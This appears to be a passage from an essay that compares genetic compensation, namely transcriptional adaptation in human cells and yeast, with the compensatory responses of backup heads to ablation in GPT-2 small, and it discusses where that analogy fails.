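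To estimate how widespread the response is in human cells, El-Brolosy and colleagues compared mutations with CRISPR interference for 84 genes. They found 754 pairs in which mutating one gene increased another's activity by at least half, and by considerably more than interference did. But in 2,559 other pairs, interference caused the larger increase, so a difference between methods isn't enough to identify transcriptional adaptation. The researchers examined five of the 754 pairs more closely, and all five responses disappeared when they removed ILF3 or a protein needed to destroy faulty mRNA.

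Transcriptional adaptation doesn't occur in all cells, and it doesn't always help. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons, but not at a later stage. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element is sufficient* notes that it can make a mutant's condition worse, depending on which genes become more active. The response depends on sequence similarity, so it can activate even a gene that can't replace the missing one.

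Yeast may lack transcriptional adaptation. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (Marszałek, Babik and colleagues, 2026) examined 282 wild strains that carried mutations of this kind in one of their two copies of a gene. The cells destroyed much of the faulty mRNA, but neither the healthy copy nor related genes generally became more active. Among the genes with the steadiest activity, the healthy copy was 2.7% more active than expected. A strain with one healthy copy may have little to compensate for, so this doesn't rule out a response to the loss of both copies. Even if yeast has the response, it can't explain the results from the yeast deletion collection, because Giaever and colleagues removed each gene's entire coding sequence and so left no faulty mRNA.

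### The method of removal matters in networks too

A mutation that removes a protein can also produce faulty mRNA with its own effects. Similarly, replacing an activation in a neural network can remove information and also have side effects, such as inserting a false signal or shrinking the residual stream.

Comparing several replacement values helps separate these effects from a response to the missing information. Conditional co-ablation found the backup heads in GPT-2 small about equally well with every kind of replacement, which suggests that they respond to the missing information. A response that appeared only under zero ablation might instead be caused by the zero vector itself.

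But when two methods disagree, we can't tell from that alone which one is misleading, so Rossi and colleagues needed further experiments on *egfl7*.

### Where the analogy fails

Cells can change how much of each protein they make and keep adjusting long after a mutation, whereas an ablated network's weights stay fixed. The network also has no equivalent of faulty mRNA activating genes with similar sequences. Ablating a head in GPT-2 small affects another head with similar weights only if the ablation changes that other head's input.

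After researchers delete a gene from a yeast strain, the strain can evolve mutations that help it grow by partly making up for the loss. Turco and colleagues estimate that such mutations raise the risk of assigning a gene the wrong function by no more than 3%.

Mutations have disabled genes throughout the evolution of yeast, so natural selection could have favoured cells that tolerate the loss. But a network trained without dropout doesn't lose components during training.

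This difference may be smaller than it seems, because tolerance of mutations could be a side effect in cells too. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that genes that protect yeast against environmental changes and random fluctuations also tend to protect it against mutations. Selection for surviving heat or food shortages could therefore have made yeast more tolerant of lost genes. Training on varied text might similarly make a network more tolerant of ablation, but we can't tell from Lehner's data.
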